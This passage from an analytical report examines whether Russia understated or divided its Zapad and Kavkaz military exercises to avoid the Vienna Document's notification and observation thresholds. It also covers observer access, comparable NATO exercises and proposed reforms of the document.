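The evidence of a common command is weaker for 2009. In his RUSI commentary, Sutyagin writes that Russia presented one exercise, Osen-2009, as three exercises called Kavkaz, Ladoga and Zapad. He calls this, and Russia's general refusal to admit that exercises follow a unified plan, a "standard trick". But the Vienna Document's test is a common command, and a unified plan does not prove one, because separate headquarters can carry out parts of the same plan. The better evidence is the secret briefing in which NATO's military staff judged that Ladoga and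 Zapad had shared a command centre, though it did not explain the basis for that judgement.

### Sailors, airmen and paratroopers

Some large Western totals include people who do not count under the Vienna Document. Under paragraph 44.1.1, a notice must give the total number of ground, amphibious, airmobile and airborne troops. That total excludes ships' crews and air force personnel, so Russia could leave out the roughly 4,800 sailors in Sutyagin's count for 2017 without breaking any rule.

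The 2013 drills for which there are figures involved 47,000 troops. Without the interior troops, the missile forces and the Northern Fleet's sailors, the total is about 24,000, which may still include airmen.

Airborne troops count towards the Vienna Document threshold. As Zapad-2017 was starting, Sutyagin complained that Russia had not declared them as part of the exercise. If the declared figure of 12,700 left out even the 2,900 on his later list, adding them brings the total to 15,600. The declared figure was already only 300 soldiers, less than one battalion, below the observation threshold of 13,000.

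A state can also say that its publicly announced figures include forces the Vienna Document does not cover. Azerbaijan's defence ministry announced up to 10,000 personnel and up to 300 rocket and artillery systems for an exercise in March 2019, but Azerbaijan did not notify it. When the United States raised the matter, Azerbaijan gave this explanation. Both figures were above the notification threshold, but the US State Department did not accuse Azerbaijan of ignoring the threshold. It found only that Azerbaijan had failed to notify at least one major exercise that year, as states without any exercise above the threshold have agreed to do. By that standard, the 200,000 personnel Russia announced for Zapad-2021 justified questions but did not prove a breach.

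### Spreading troops over time

Kavkaz-2016 is the best test of whether a state may spread its troops over time. Russia declared 12,500 troops. According to Litzenberger, the Russian news agency TASS reported after the exercise that more than 120,000 soldiers and civilians had taken part, but that no more than 12,500 had been in the southern area at the same time. Sutyagin gives the total as 222,000 without naming a source. NATO's table has 120,000, so his number may be a slip.

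Russia was right that simultaneous strength is the proper measure. The notification threshold applies when an exercise reaches a given size "at any time", which describes a peak. The rules on observers support this reading, because under the Stockholm text observers stay until the exercise falls below the threshold for the last time. A running total of participants could never fall back below the threshold. A cumulative count would also treat a season of small drills as one large exercise.

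For the same reason, Kavkaz-2009 should not be counted toward Zapad-2009, and the rule does not cover the months-long training season that Petraitis describes unless its parts were in the field together.

But a peak figure must cover the whole exercise, and the TASS report gives one only for "the southern area". According to Norberg and Simpson, the 120,000 took part across the country. If all of them had exercised in the south, 12,500 at a time, Russia would have needed at least ten full rotations. That is hard to imagine in a strategic exercise like Zapad, whose main phase lasts about a week. Most of the 120,000 were probably elsewhere or in minor supporting roles. The public figures do not include how many land troops were in the field at once, inside the zone of application and under the same command as those in the south. Without that number, the figures are not enough to establish a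 false declaration or a breach of the text.

Observers could have checked the figure of 12,500 troops. Russia instead invited foreign military attachés in Moscow, including those from NATO countries, to a one-day briefing at a site in Crimea, which it had seized from Ukraine in 2014. The NATO attachés boycotted the briefing.

Another way to use timing is to bring troops in before an exercise's declared start. Litzenberger cites officials who said that signs along Belarus's western border had warned residents about Zapad-2017 from the beginning of August to the end of September, although the declared dates were 14 to 20 September. Troops who arrive early still count if they stay for the main phase. Paragraph 40.3.1 also covers concentrations of forces, at the same notification levels as exercises.

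A state has no need to divide a snap exercise, because snap exercises are exempt from the 42-day rule whatever their size. On 26 February 2014 Russia gave notice of one with 38,000 soldiers, according to Lüdeking (2014), while Litzenberger puts the true number at 150,000.

### What an honest declaration would have required

For Zapad-2017, which began on 14 September, the cost of declaring more troops would have risen in steps.

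| Land troops declared | Notice to other states | Observers | Allowance used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,700 | calendar by 15 November 2016, details by 3 August 2017 | none | none |
| 17,300 | the same | two from each state | one of six exercises a year above 13,000 |
| 30,000 | the same | two from each state | also one of three a year above 25,000 |
| 45,000 or 70,000 | the same, and a first notice by 15 November 2015 | two from each state | the only one above 40,000 in three calendar years |

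The Vienna Document treats 45,000 and 70,000 troops alike, so it mattered less which figure was nearer the truth than whether the total exceeded 40,000. The range of 38,000 to 52,000 for the whole of Zapad-2017 falls to roughly 30,000 to 44,000 without the 4,800 sailors and the 3,000 troops on Sakhalin, which is outside the zone of application. Excluding airmen would lower it further. An honest count may therefore have been under 40,000, in which case Russia could have held the same exercise legitimately, with ordinary notice and up to 112 foreign observers.

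Russia's rotation puts Kavkaz in the year before Zapad, as in 2012 and 2013, 2016 and 2017, and 2020 and 2021. The Vienna Document would have allowed only one exercise in each pair to exceed 40,000 troops in the zone. The evidence does not show that either Kavkaz-2016 or Zapad-2017 did.

### The verdicts

NATO's spokeswoman, Oana Lungescu, said that all the activities of September 2017 "together constituted a single strategic exercise". This is plausible as a military judgement, but it does not apply the Vienna Document's test. The activities that NATO's magazine listed included naval battles in the Pacific and launches of intercontinental missiles, which would not count towards the troop thresholds even if one headquarters had directed them all. The same article's accusation that Russia violated the document's "spirit and intent" concerns the document's purpose.

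Litzenberger accuses Russia of "gaming" the system. His main evidence is that NATO officials told him Russia had declared every exercise since 1991 to be below 13,000 troops, and that OSCE data showed it had never hosted an observation for an exercise above that level. The officials' claim has at least one exception, the snap exercise of 38,000 in 2014. His three recent examples also vary in strength, because much of Vostok-2014 and Tsentr-2015 took place outside the zone of application, and only Kavkaz-2016 took place mainly inside it. The pattern still matters because a state with the largest army in Europe would rarely need to stay just below 13,000 for military reasons.

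Sutyagin makes the strongest claim, that Russia's practice had undermined the Vienna Document "in both spirit and letter", and he predicted that Russia would keep violating it. For 2017 he relied on the forecast that he later had to reduce. His best evidence of a false number comes from Kavkaz-2008. The announced figure was 8,000 troops, but official Russian sources gave 15,000 after the exercise, which fits General Netkachev's statement that the ministry had understated the number.

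The American government has been more cautious in its yearly compliance reports. The 2020 report, which covers 2019, found that Russia's "selective implementation" of some provisions had reduced transparency and raised concerns. Elsewhere it used firmer language, stating that Russia "failed" to report certain units and aircraft and was "in violation" of the Open Skies Treaty. The difference is partly because the Vienna Document is only politically binding. The report does not accuse Russia of breaking a threshold by dividing an exercise, but this is weak evidence about Zapad because the strategic exercise of 2019 was Tsentr.

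The edition of the U.S. compliance report that covers 2021 is more relevant because a Zapad exercise took place that year. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (2022), it again accused Russia of applying the Vienna Document selectively. Moscow rejected these reports. Zakharova (2021), in *Comment by Foreign Ministry Spokeswoman Maria Zakharova*, complained that the earlier 2021 edition lacked "any conclusive evidence", though she was speaking of the whole report, not just of exercises.

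The wording changed after the invasion of Ukraine. The US State Department (2023) found that Russia had "failed to adhere" to its commitments by not giving notice of three troop concentrations in January and February 2022, in Belarus, near Belgorod in western Russia, and in Crimea. It estimated their size from the number of battalion tactical groups. The 22 groups near Belgorod, at 750 men each, had about 16,500 troops, with some 660 armoured combat vehicles and 396 guns. The force would have stayed below the notification threshold only if each group had fewer than 410 men and no more than 11 of its 18 guns. The State Department thought such shortages in every group very unlikely and concluded that the force had "almost certainly" exceeded the thresholds for both notification and observation.

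This estimate used the same order-of-battle method that went wrong in the forecasts for 2017, but it started from groups already in the field. It also avoided the question of command. The three concentrations plainly served one operation, and their nearly 60 groups would have come to about 45,000 men, enough to break the ceiling. The State Department nevertheless assessed each concentration against the thresholds separately. It held Russia responsible for notifying the force in Belarus and also faulted Belarus as the host. For Zapad-2017, where most of the separate forces were below a threshold, nobody could make a finding without first showing that those forces belonged together.

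### Which charge fits which exercise

| Exercise | False number | Division against the text | Breach of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavkaz-2008 | probable, if the 15,000 were land troops | not the issue | yes |
| Zapad-2009 | unproven, since NATO's 18,000 came without a list of units | possible, if Ladoga shared a command centre | yes, on NATO's figures |
| Zapad-2013 | not shown | probable, since one exercise covered both countries | partly, since Russia briefed the OSCE and hosted about 60 attachés |
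| Kavkaz-2016 | unproven | unproven without a peak figure for the whole zone | probable |
| Zapad-2017 | probable for the Russian ranges | probable, if one command covered Belarus and Luga | yes, though less so in Belarus |
| Zapad-2021 | unresolved | probable on the governments' own figures | yes |

For the Zapad series, the strongest evidence that Russia gave a false number is Sutyagin's list of units on the announced Russian ranges in 2017, although Russia could answer that some of them were there for other training. General Gerasimov's figure of 20,000 for the Mulino range in 2021 is weaker evidence, because he may have counted people whom the Vienna Document's rules leave out.

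Whether dividing an exercise broke the Vienna Document depends less on information about hidden troops than on agreement about what the text means. The case for a violation is strong for 2013 and 2021 because Russia and Belarus presented a single exercise in two countries, and their own figures add up to far more than 13,000 troops. To defend the division, one would have to show that the two countries' forces never came under a common operational command, which is possible but would be odd for allies practising fighting together.

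Germany's experts found no formal violation in 2009, and their judgement still seems sound for that year. If NATO's secret count was right and covered only land forces, the violation was underreporting. Otherwise, there is little evidence of a violation beyond the possibility that the exercises shared a command centre.

The charge that splitting the exercise breached the Vienna Document's purpose is the easiest to support, because foreign officers did not get the access they should have had to a force of 20,000 or more. It would be the weakest charge in court, but no court enforces the document. States agreed to it to give one another confidence, so the loss of confidence matters more than it would under an ordinary treaty. However, if purpose alone decided whether a state had complied, a state could accuse its neighbour over an honest exercise of 12,000 troops, and the thresholds would no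 longer settle what each state must do.

### Why inspections and questions could not settle it

Inspectors can count the soldiers on a training range, but the dispute was over who commanded them and how many others were in the field at the same time. Even if all three of a year's inspection teams had come during Zapad-2021 and each had split into two pairs, they could have been on only six of the 15 or more Russian ranges at once. A commander might have told them which headquarters gave him his orders, but he could have described his part as a separate drill.

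The procedure for requesting an explanation is poorly suited to scheduled exercises. Paragraph 16 covers "unusual and unscheduled" activities outside the troops' normal peacetime locations, but Russia holds Zapad every four years and announces it in advance. The United States asked its questions in September 2021 under other business at an OSCE meeting, two days before the exercise began. A reply under paragraph 16 would still have been Russia's own account of the exercise. Governments that disagreed with it had no arbiter to turn to, and the OSCE could not adopt a common interpretation without Russia's consent.

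In February 2022 Ukraine used paragraph 16. Russia replied that it was not conducting any significant activity that it had to provide information about, and then refused to attend two meetings. It apparently argued that the procedure applies only above the notification thresholds. The State Department rejects this argument because the paragraph contains no such condition. If Russia were right, a state could avoid questions about a divided exercise by pointing to the small size of each part. Inspections also failed in the same weeks. Russia accepted a Latvian request on 11 January to inspect the area around Bryansk, near Belarus and Ukraine, but cancelled the inspection ten days later, citing the pandemic.

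The Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly observation aircraft over one another's territory, offered another way to check. From 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, where part of Zapad takes place, to 500 kilometres, and in 2017 it rejected three American flight plans that exceeded the limit. Photographs could have helped establish how many vehicles were in the field on the same day, though not who commanded the troops.

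In September 2019 Russia also refused to let an American and Canadian team fly over Tsentr-2019, saying that the exercise made the airspace around Orenburg dangerous. The team offered to cross the area at 37,000 feet, 10,000 feet above the restricted zone. Russia refused again, although its own notice to pilots would have allowed an airliner to fly the same route.

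## What did Russia reply, and do NATO states divide their exercises too?

Russian and Belarusian officials gave their fullest defence over Zapad-2017. About a week before it began, Alexander Grushko, Russia's ambassador to NATO, told reporters that Russia did not expect any drill to involve more than 13,000 troops. He said Russia would admit observers if the exercises met the Vienna Document's threshold, and "if not, not". Schultz (2017), in *NATO skeptical of Russian Zapad exercise*, reports that Grushko thought his briefing to the NATO-Russia Council should end the rumours of 100,000 troops "carved up" into groups too small to report.

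### The case for Russia

The Russian foreign ministry defended the exercise in a statement of 25 August, quoted in TASS's *West-2017 military drills purely defensive* (2017). It compared the total of 12,700 troops and their equipment with the level at which observers become mandatory. The declared 250 tanks, 430 other armoured vehicles and 200 guns were all below the observation thresholds.

The ministry added the two countries' troops together instead of arguing that Belarus and Russia should each count separately, so its defence depended on whether the figure of 12,700 was accurate.

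Russia also argued that the other drills in September were unrelated to Zapad. According to Oxford Analytica, Russia did not notify the OSCE of them because it regarded them as domestic and outside the Vienna Document. Grushko complained in October that NATO countries were "counting all the military activities that took place in the Russian Federation" as part of Zapad (Nordwall, 2017, *NATO Challenges Russia on Scope of War Games*).

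He had a point. Kofman notes that parallel exercises and annual checks take place at that time of year, and calls it debatable which of them belonged to Zapad. Giles adds that counting NATO's exercises this way would wrongly merge many small, unrelated ones into a single operation, though he still regards Russia's misreporting of troop numbers as an established way of evading the rules.

Russia's deputy defence minister, Alexander Fomin, weakened the argument in a briefing on 29 August. According to BelTA's *Russian Defense Ministry* (2017), he said preparations for Zapad began in March with a command exercise in Moscow. The "joint command of the regional military group" then held one in Minsk, and further staff exercises followed in July and August. Staff training in spring does not add troops to a September total. But the Vienna Document's test is whether forces are under a joint command,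 and Fomin named one for Russian and Belarusian forces. BelTA's report does not specify whether that command also directed the troops on the Russian ranges.

Russia and Belarus also pointed to their openness. Russian officers briefed NATO on 13 July. Belarus briefed the OSCE states and, according to BelTA, formally notified them on 2 August, 43 days before the exercise began. Fomin called Russia's defence ministry the most transparent in the world and said it had never hidden an exercise, according to Interfax's *Zapad 2017 exercise is not aggression* (2017).

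After the July briefing, NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said in remarks NATO published that such voluntary exchanges "do not substitute for the mandatory transparency" of the Vienna Document. His objection depends on the exercise being above the threshold, which nobody could show two months before it took place.

### The failed forecasts

Russia's most effective argument was that the Western forecasts had been wrong. Interfax's *Allegations of Russia's understating Zapad 2017 parameters "baseless"* (2017) reports that Grushko said on 26 October that the accusations of understatement were "not based on anything" and predated the exercise. Five days after the exercise, Chatham House's *Five Things to Know About the Zapad-2017 Military Exercise* (2017) concluded that the real number was almost certainly below the early Western reports, so the Kremlin could "credibly claim" that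 the West had overreacted.

According to Eurasia Daily Monitor, Russian commentators presented Zapad as a standard, long-planned exercise that had justified none of the alarm. Their main example of that alarm was the German defence minister's figure of 100,000 troops. Moscow also published figures on the rise in foreign reconnaissance flights near its borders during the exercise.

Russia was also right that its troops would not stay in Belarus after the exercise. Ukraine's chief of general staff claimed afterwards that Russia had left troops hidden there. TASS's *Russian Defense Ministry refutes claims about troops left in Belarus after Zapad-2017* (2017) reports that Moscow denied this on 30 September. By 26 October, Stoltenberg was saying that there was no indication of troops left behind.

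But a wrong forecast of 100,000 does not make the declared 12,700 correct. By the time Grushko spoke in late October, Sutyagin had published his list of units, which gave the charge of understatement a basis it had lacked in September. Eurasia Daily Monitor judged both numbers wrong, calling the German figure "massively exaggerated" and Russia's claim to have stayed below 13,000 "certainly false". Nordwall reports that NATO was still claiming that nearly 100,000 troops had taken part, which helped Grushko's case.

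### What the visitors saw in Belarus

Belarus invited two military observers each from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Ukraine. In a separate programme, it invited about 90 foreign officials and attachés to a shorter visit at the end.

Lieutenant Colonel Thomas Möller, one of the two Swedes, described the longer tour to Deutsche Welle. From 16 to 21 September he visited four training areas. At Ruzhany the observers watched aircraft and helicopters bomb targets for a couple of hours. At Osipovichi they saw artillery, tanks and armoured vehicles fire, and at Domanovo they saw air defence units. The last stop was Borisov (Barysau), where President Lukashenko attended the finale.

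Möller said the hosts answered every question openly. The observers could talk to officers as much as they liked, but hardly met any soldiers despite asking several times. The soldiers spent the mornings in their vehicles and were five kilometres away when the firing ended.

Reporters from the Ukrainian outlet Hromadske, who joined the observers at Ruzhany, had a poorer view. According to Hromadske's *No 'Little Green Men' Here*, it was pouring and clouds hid the aircraft, while an announcer described over a loudspeaker what they were doing. Belarusian escorts accompanied the observers from breakfast onwards. One foreign officer told the reporters that "we can't decide where to go and what to watch". Hromadske calls him a Swiss colonel named Mueller, but he was almost certainly Möller, since Belarus had not invited Switzerland.

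Möller believed the declared figure of 12,700 troops, but he did not claim to have counted them and said an observer could not tell 12,700 from 13,061. He had seen only the Belarusian ranges, so his evidence supports the figure for Belarus but does not cover the troops in Russia.

Alex Tiersky attended the shorter programme for the U.S. Helsinki Commission, an agency that monitors compliance with the Helsinki Final Act. He received a briefing on 19 September and watched a live-fire demonstration at Borisov the next day. In the commission's *Witness to ZAPAD* (2017), he praised Belarus's voluntary steps and found the information valuable, but wrote that the visit gave guests little chance to verify the exercise's scale for themselves.

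| | Observation under the Vienna Document | Belarus, seven countries | Belarus, invited guests | Russia, Luga range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may come | two observers from every participating state | two each from seven states | about 90 people | guests whom Russia chose |
| How long | while the exercise is above the threshold | 16–21 September | 19–20 September | the final stage |
| What they see | the major combat units, with daily updates | four of the six Belarusian ranges | a briefing and one demonstration | a demonstration on one range |
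| Contact with troops | commanders and soldiers, whenever possible | officers, hardly any soldiers | mainly briefing officers | under strict control, according to NATO |

For the seven countries, the Belarusian tour was fairly close to real observation. The host also draws up the programme for real observation, so escorts and a tight schedule do not by themselves make a visit inferior. But no state had a right to attend the tour. Belarus could have withdrawn the invitation, and the fifty or so other states had no claim to a place. The observers also missed the first two days and the whole Russian side of the exercise. NATO said that Belarus's efforts "fall short", according to RFE/RL's *Belarus Invites Observers To Monitor 'Zapad 2017' Exercises, But NATO Critical* (2017).

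The Russian army's newspaper later reported that seven countries had carried out an "inspection" under the Vienna Document, according to Interfax's *Representatives from 7 states inspect Zapad 2017 exercise area* (2017). Belarus had invited the same seven, so the newspaper was almost certainly describing Möller's tour. An inspection would have been stronger than that tour, because inspectors choose where they go and Belarus had chosen for these visitors.

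### The visitors' day near St Petersburg

TASS's *Russia invites foreign military top brass and journalists to West-2017 drills* (2017) reported that Russia had invited senior foreign officers, diplomats and attachés to the final stage at the Luga range, and that a defence ministry source had promised press tours for Western journalists. Representatives of 70 foreign news outlets attended the briefing in Moscow on 29 August. But Giles found that Russia, unlike Belarus, had "emphatically" not invited major Western media to the exercise itself.

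Möller, Tiersky and the Hromadske reporters were all in Belarus, so they could not check the figure most in doubt, the 2,500 troops declared for the Russian ranges. Guests who spend one day at one of those ranges, watching a display the host chose, cannot tell how many other battalions are training nearby.

Litzenberger, the former American diplomat at NATO, calls such days "window dressing" that deflects attention from Russia's failure to follow the observation rules. He also suggests that Russia keeps foreigners at a distance for fear of embarrassment. During Zapad-2017, a Russian helicopter accidentally fired at spectators.

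### Sweden's 12,400 and Poland's 17,000

In remarks translated in MEMRI's *Russia-NATO Update*, Grushko also contrasted the "propaganda campaign" over Zapad with NATO's "provocative" exercises and its new deployments in Central and Eastern Europe. He was objecting to where and why NATO exercises. Whether NATO states also divide their exercises is a separate question that has to be judged by troop numbers and command arrangements.

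The closest Western parallel comes from Sweden, which was not yet a NATO member. Its Aurora-17 exercise overlapped with Zapad and involved about 21,000 troops, with help from seven other nations, according to *Dealing with the Russian Bear*, an analysis by the Italian institute IAI. Möller said that media reports put the number at 19,000 to 20,000, but that Sweden had reported only about 12,400 under the Vienna Document. That is 600 below the observation threshold, compared with 300 below for Zapad's declared figure.

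The ratios are also close. Aurora's public total was between 1.5 and 1.7 times the number Sweden reported, and Sutyagin's figure of 23,000 for the areas reserved for Zapad is 1.8 times the declared figure. A Russian official could fairly ask why the Zapad gap is treated as a scandal when the Aurora gap is not.

Möller replied that the Vienna Document does not count the navy or the air force, and by the same rule he would leave out Russia's rocket forces, railway troops and interior troops. These exclusions are a legitimate reason for a gap, but in Sweden's case they would have to cover more than a third of the participants, and he gave no breakdown. They cannot explain the whole gap in Russia's case, because Sutyagin's list for the Luga range includes tank and motorised rifle battalions, which everyone agrees must count. A similar list of the Swedish units would show whether Aurora's land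 troops stayed below 13,000.

Poland's Dragon-17 also overlapped with Zapad. IAI reports that 17,000 troops from nine NATO countries, Georgia and Ukraine took part. That total may include sailors and airmen, so it does not show whether Poland had to invite observers.

Treating every Western exercise around the Baltic that month as one operation would mean adding Aurora and Dragon together, for a total of 38,000 troops, which happens to be the bottom of the range for Zapad-2017 as a whole. Most people in Warsaw or Stockholm would reject that total because each country was running its own exercise. To prove that the two were one operation, Russia would have to name a headquarters that directed both, as its critics have to do for Belarus and Luga.

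### Exercises that NATO states opened

NATO members have also held exercises above the threshold and admitted observers. Litzenberger, a former American official arguing against Russia, cites Saber Guardian 2017, an American-led exercise of some 25,000 troops, nearly twice the observation threshold. He gives only the total, without the notice or a list of units, so his article does not show whether the organisers left related drills out of the count. Even so, a state that opens an exercise of 25,000 troops to observers has not understated its size to keep them away.

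*The Future of the Vienna Document* (Shakirov 2019) reproduces a NATO photograph of international observers at Trident Juncture, NATO's 2018 exercise in Norway. The photograph shows that foreign officers attended, but not whether the rules obliged Norway to invite them.

Western states also run overlapping exercises under separate names, announce public totals larger than their Vienna Document figures, and sometimes report a number just below 13,000, so some of what Russia does is ordinary. The main difference is that Russia has declared a number just below the threshold for one exercise after another in its west, while the single Swedish figure of 12,400 could easily be chance.

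Russia also had better means of testing its suspicions than NATO did. Inspection quotas meant that all NATO members had to share three inspections of Russia a year with everyone else, while Russia could in principle inspect every European NATO member once a year, if other countries had not used up the places. A joint Russian and Belarusian team inspected Britain in April 2018, as another of Shakirov's photographs shows. Access had worsened by 2025, when Belarus accused NATO states, especially Poland, of refusing to explain the size of their exercises. Taranov thinks they probably refused because Belarus had attached conditions of its own.

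Shakirov, a Russian analyst writing for the PIR Center in Moscow, maintains that Russia's exercises below 13,000 troops meet its formal commitments. But he doesn't dispute NATO's claim that Russia had held no exercise above that level since 1991. He suggests that Russia hold one fully observed exercise as a gesture, ideally in return for Western steps. This would have used up only one of the six exercises of that size allowed to Russia each year. Two years later, for Zapad-2021, Russia again invited no observers under the Vienna Document.

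## Which changes to the Vienna Document would have covered the divided exercises?

Governments were proposing to tighten the Vienna Document long before Zapad-2017. At the end of 2011, the Forum for Security Co-operation, the OSCE body that negotiates the text, had about eighteen proposals before it. The list below gives the main proposals that bear on divided exercises, including later ones.

| Proposal | Who proposed it | When |
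|---|---|---|
| Lower notification thresholds for troops and all main weapons | 35 states | 2010 |
| Notice of one exercise a year below the thresholds, from states with none above them | Russia, with eleven co-sponsors by July 2011 | states adopted a voluntary version in October 2012 |
| Lower notification thresholds, in a non-binding resolution | a Lithuanian member of the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly | June 2012 |
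| Lower notification thresholds | France, with all EU members | around 2016 |
| Additional inspections during crises | the United States and Russia | around 2016 |
| Independent fact-finding missions | Germany | around 2016 |
| A package of lower thresholds, more inspections, larger teams and more openness about no-notice drills | Germany and 33 other states | October 2019 |

### Lower thresholds

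The present thresholds, including the 9,000 troops at which states must give notice of an exercise, date from 1992. Pierre von Arx, who coordinated the talks on the text, explains in *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control* (2012) why many states found them out of date. In 1986 a Soviet motor rifle division had 14,300 men, so a whole division could not exercise without passing the 13,000 at which the Stockholm rules required notice. Armies now operate mainly in brigades and task forces of 3,000 to 5,000, he writes, so a full brigade can exercise without coming near 9,000.

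The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) contained no new figures. Von Arx called the 2010 figures a realistic basis for negotiation but did not quote them. His range for a brigade gives two values to test, 5,000 and 3,000 troops.

With an observation threshold of 5,000 troops, Belarus would have had to invite observers from every participating state in 2017, because it declared 10,200 troops on its soil. It would also have had to do so for Zapad-2009, which had a declared total of 12,500 troops, most of them in Belarus. But Russia declared only 2,500 troops on its own ranges in 2017, which is below even a threshold of 3,000. Sutyagin's list has about 7,100 troops on those ranges, so a lower threshold would have opened them to observers only if Russia had declared its troops honestly.

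This assumes that the two governments would have declared the same figures under different rules, which is unlikely, since their declared totals were repeatedly just below 13,000. They could have understated the numbers further or divided the exercise into smaller parts.

A threshold of 5,000 troops would have made understating troop numbers much harder. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for Zapad-2017, some 4,600 fewer than the 17,300 in Sutyagin's count for the announced ranges. To get below 5,000, they would have had to leave out more than 12,000, and foreign observers would probably have noticed a force several times larger than its declaration.

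Splitting the exercises into smaller parts would have been easy. The table gives the fewest separate exercises needed to keep each one below the observation threshold.

| Force | Threshold 13,000 | Threshold 5,000 | Threshold 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zapad-2017, Belarus (10,200) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Zapad-2017, announced Russian ranges (7,100) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Zapad-2017, both countries with nearby sites (23,000) | 2 | 5 | 8 |
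| Ladoga and Zapad 2009, NATO's secret count (33,000) | 3 | 7 | 12 |

Zapad-2017 used six ranges in Belarus and three in Russia. If each range counted as a separate exercise, the two governments could have stayed below 3,000 troops per exercise with almost no redeployment, as long as no range held too many. Belarus might not have wanted to split the count, since it published one total for its territory and invited foreigners to see part of the exercise, but Russia had already shown that it was willing to.

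Lower troop thresholds would have made less difference in 2009 than it seems. NATO's military staff counted 15,000 troops in Ladoga alone. If that count was correct and they were land troops, the rules already required observers.

### Adding up linked exercises

A different kind of rule would count exercises together when they overlap in time, lie within a set distance and involve the same forces or allies. In the OSCE's *928e séance plénière du Forum* (2019), the French record of the meeting where Germany announced the 2019 package, the American, German and Romanian delegations described the package without mentioning such a rule. Anthony came close to the idea when he suggested clarifying what states need to report.

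A lower threshold reduces how large each part of a split exercise can be without observers, while an adding-up rule determines which parts count as one exercise. The adding-up rule would have covered both test cases, even at the existing threshold of 13,000 and with the governments' own figures. In 2009, Zapad was declared at 12,500 troops and overlapped with Ladoga for three weeks, so 500 land troops in Ladoga would have been enough to require observers. In 2017, the airborne troops on Sutyagin's list, who trained in the same week, would have been more than enough.

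An adding-up rule would also have discouraged states from splitting exercises. A general staff can get around a lower threshold by dividing an exercise on paper and running it exactly as planned. To get around an adding-up rule, it would have to separate the parts by weeks or by hundreds of kilometres, and the commanders would lose the chance to practise one battle with all their forces.

However, an adding-up rule would require states to disclose much more. They would also have to list exercises below the thresholds, perhaps down to battalion size, with the dates, place, number of land troops and directing headquarters of each. Armies would be reluctant to share this, since a year of such lists would reveal a good deal about how they plan to fight.

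Russia refused to give even a small part of this information in 2021. When other delegations asked how it had calculated its figure of 6,400 troops for Zapad-2021, it advised them to read the Vienna Document, according to the American statement in the OSCE's *Séance spéciale du Forum pour la coopération en matière de sécurité* (2021).

If a government left a drill off its list, another state that photographed the unlisted battalion on a range would have proof that the list was false. The argument would no longer depend on who commanded the battalion, which outsiders can rarely find out.

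The details would be hard to negotiate. The Luga range and the Barysau range in Belarus are about 500 kilometres apart, so a distance limit of 300 kilometres would have missed the link between them, which mattered most in 2017. A limit of 600 kilometres would have included Luga but left out the Northern Fleet's land units on the Kola Peninsula. It might also have counted Sweden's Aurora-17 and Poland's Dragon-17 as one exercise if any country sent troops to both. To prevent that, the rule could apply only to exercises with the same host or the same headquarters, but a headquarters test would bring back the old dispute.

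Similarly, if only overlapping exercises were counted together, Russia could have kept Ladoga and Zapad separate by ending Ladoga the day before Zapad began. A rule that also combined exercises held a week or two apart would prevent this, but the thresholds would no longer be based on the number of troops in the field at the same time.

Russia would have another reason to object, because its training year ends in September, when many units are on the ranges anyway, and adding them up could push the total past the ceiling of 40,000 troops. States could avoid this by applying the rule to notification and observation but not to the ceilings.

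### Inspections, no-notice drills and voluntary notice

The 2019 package included modest increases in the number of inspections and the size of inspection teams. The American delegation pointed out that larger teams were originally a Russian idea. A team of six, working in three pairs instead of two, could have visited all three announced Russian ranges of Zapad-2017 on the same day, and inspectors could have seen the difference between 2,500 and 7,100 troops. More inspections would also have helped in 2009, when the yearly quota tended to run out long before September, but neither change would have established who was in command at Ladoga.

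The package also provided for inspections outside the quota when a state had raised concerns about unusual activity. The American delegation argued in 2021 that such inspections would have eased tension that spring, when Russia gave Ukraine no serious answer about its troop movements. They would have been less useful for a scheduled exercise like Zapad.

More openness about snap exercises would not have changed the count for either exercise, since neither was one, but it might have helped outsiders follow the preparations. The European Leadership Network says Russia moves units in summer to the areas chosen for the September peak, often as part of surprise readiness checks. If Russia had to brief other states on those checks, those states would know in August which brigades were near the ranges and could look for them again in September.

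Russia sponsored the only one of these ideas that states adopted, voluntary notice of exercises below the thresholds. According to von Arx, the original proposal would have required every state that had no exercise above the thresholds to announce one below them. The OSCE (2012) decision let each state choose whether to do so. Russia gave voluntary notice of Zapad-2021 but not of Zapad-2017.

The United States said in 2019 that voluntary measures could not replace binding ones because not every state would carry them out, or carry them out equally. Zapad-2017 supports this argument. Belarus was more open than Russia, so outsiders learned most about the Belarusian part of the exercise, where the figures were least in doubt.

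### Why the reforms failed

The participating states amend the Vienna Document by consensus, so any one government can block a change. For much of the 2000s the resistance came from the West. Shakirov notes that Western states gave the talks little priority. In 2007 Russia suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which capped the numbers of tanks, artillery and aircraft, and some states then refused to negotiate on the Vienna Document at all. Russia complained about this, and in 2010 it helped to restart the talks with a minor decision about national holidays.

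Russia changed its position in the spring of 2011. It was now willing to agree only to technical changes and wanted to leave substantial ones until the future of conventional arms control was clearer. According to von Arx, it gave three reasons: it did not want new commitments during its military reforms, it had lost many of its arms control experts, and the prospects for a wider agreement were uncertain. He also observed that the 2010 thresholds would have meant almost no extra notices for Western states and many more for Russia. Russia was therefore already linking substantial changes to wider arms control three years before it annexed Crimea, and this became its standard answer after 2014.

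The 2011 edition called for a special meeting at least every five years to reissue the text. At the first such meeting, on 9 November 2016, Russia urged the others to concentrate on carrying out the existing rules and creating the conditions for broader talks, and the states reached no consensus. Russia also rejected the 2019 package, which was sponsored by all NATO members and Sweden, Finland, Georgia and Ukraine.

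On 20 October 2021, five weeks after Zapad-2021, the Austrian chair proposed a much smaller change, a new edition that would only incorporate decisions every state had already adopted. Britain and Canada called this an administrative task. Russia asked the chair to record that there was no consensus. It argued that the words "as appropriate", which other states had insisted on, made reissuing the document a recommendation. It added that states had adopted nearly all earlier editions at summits, and only when they contained major amendments. The first argument has some force as a reading of the text, but neither shows what harm an updated edition would have done.

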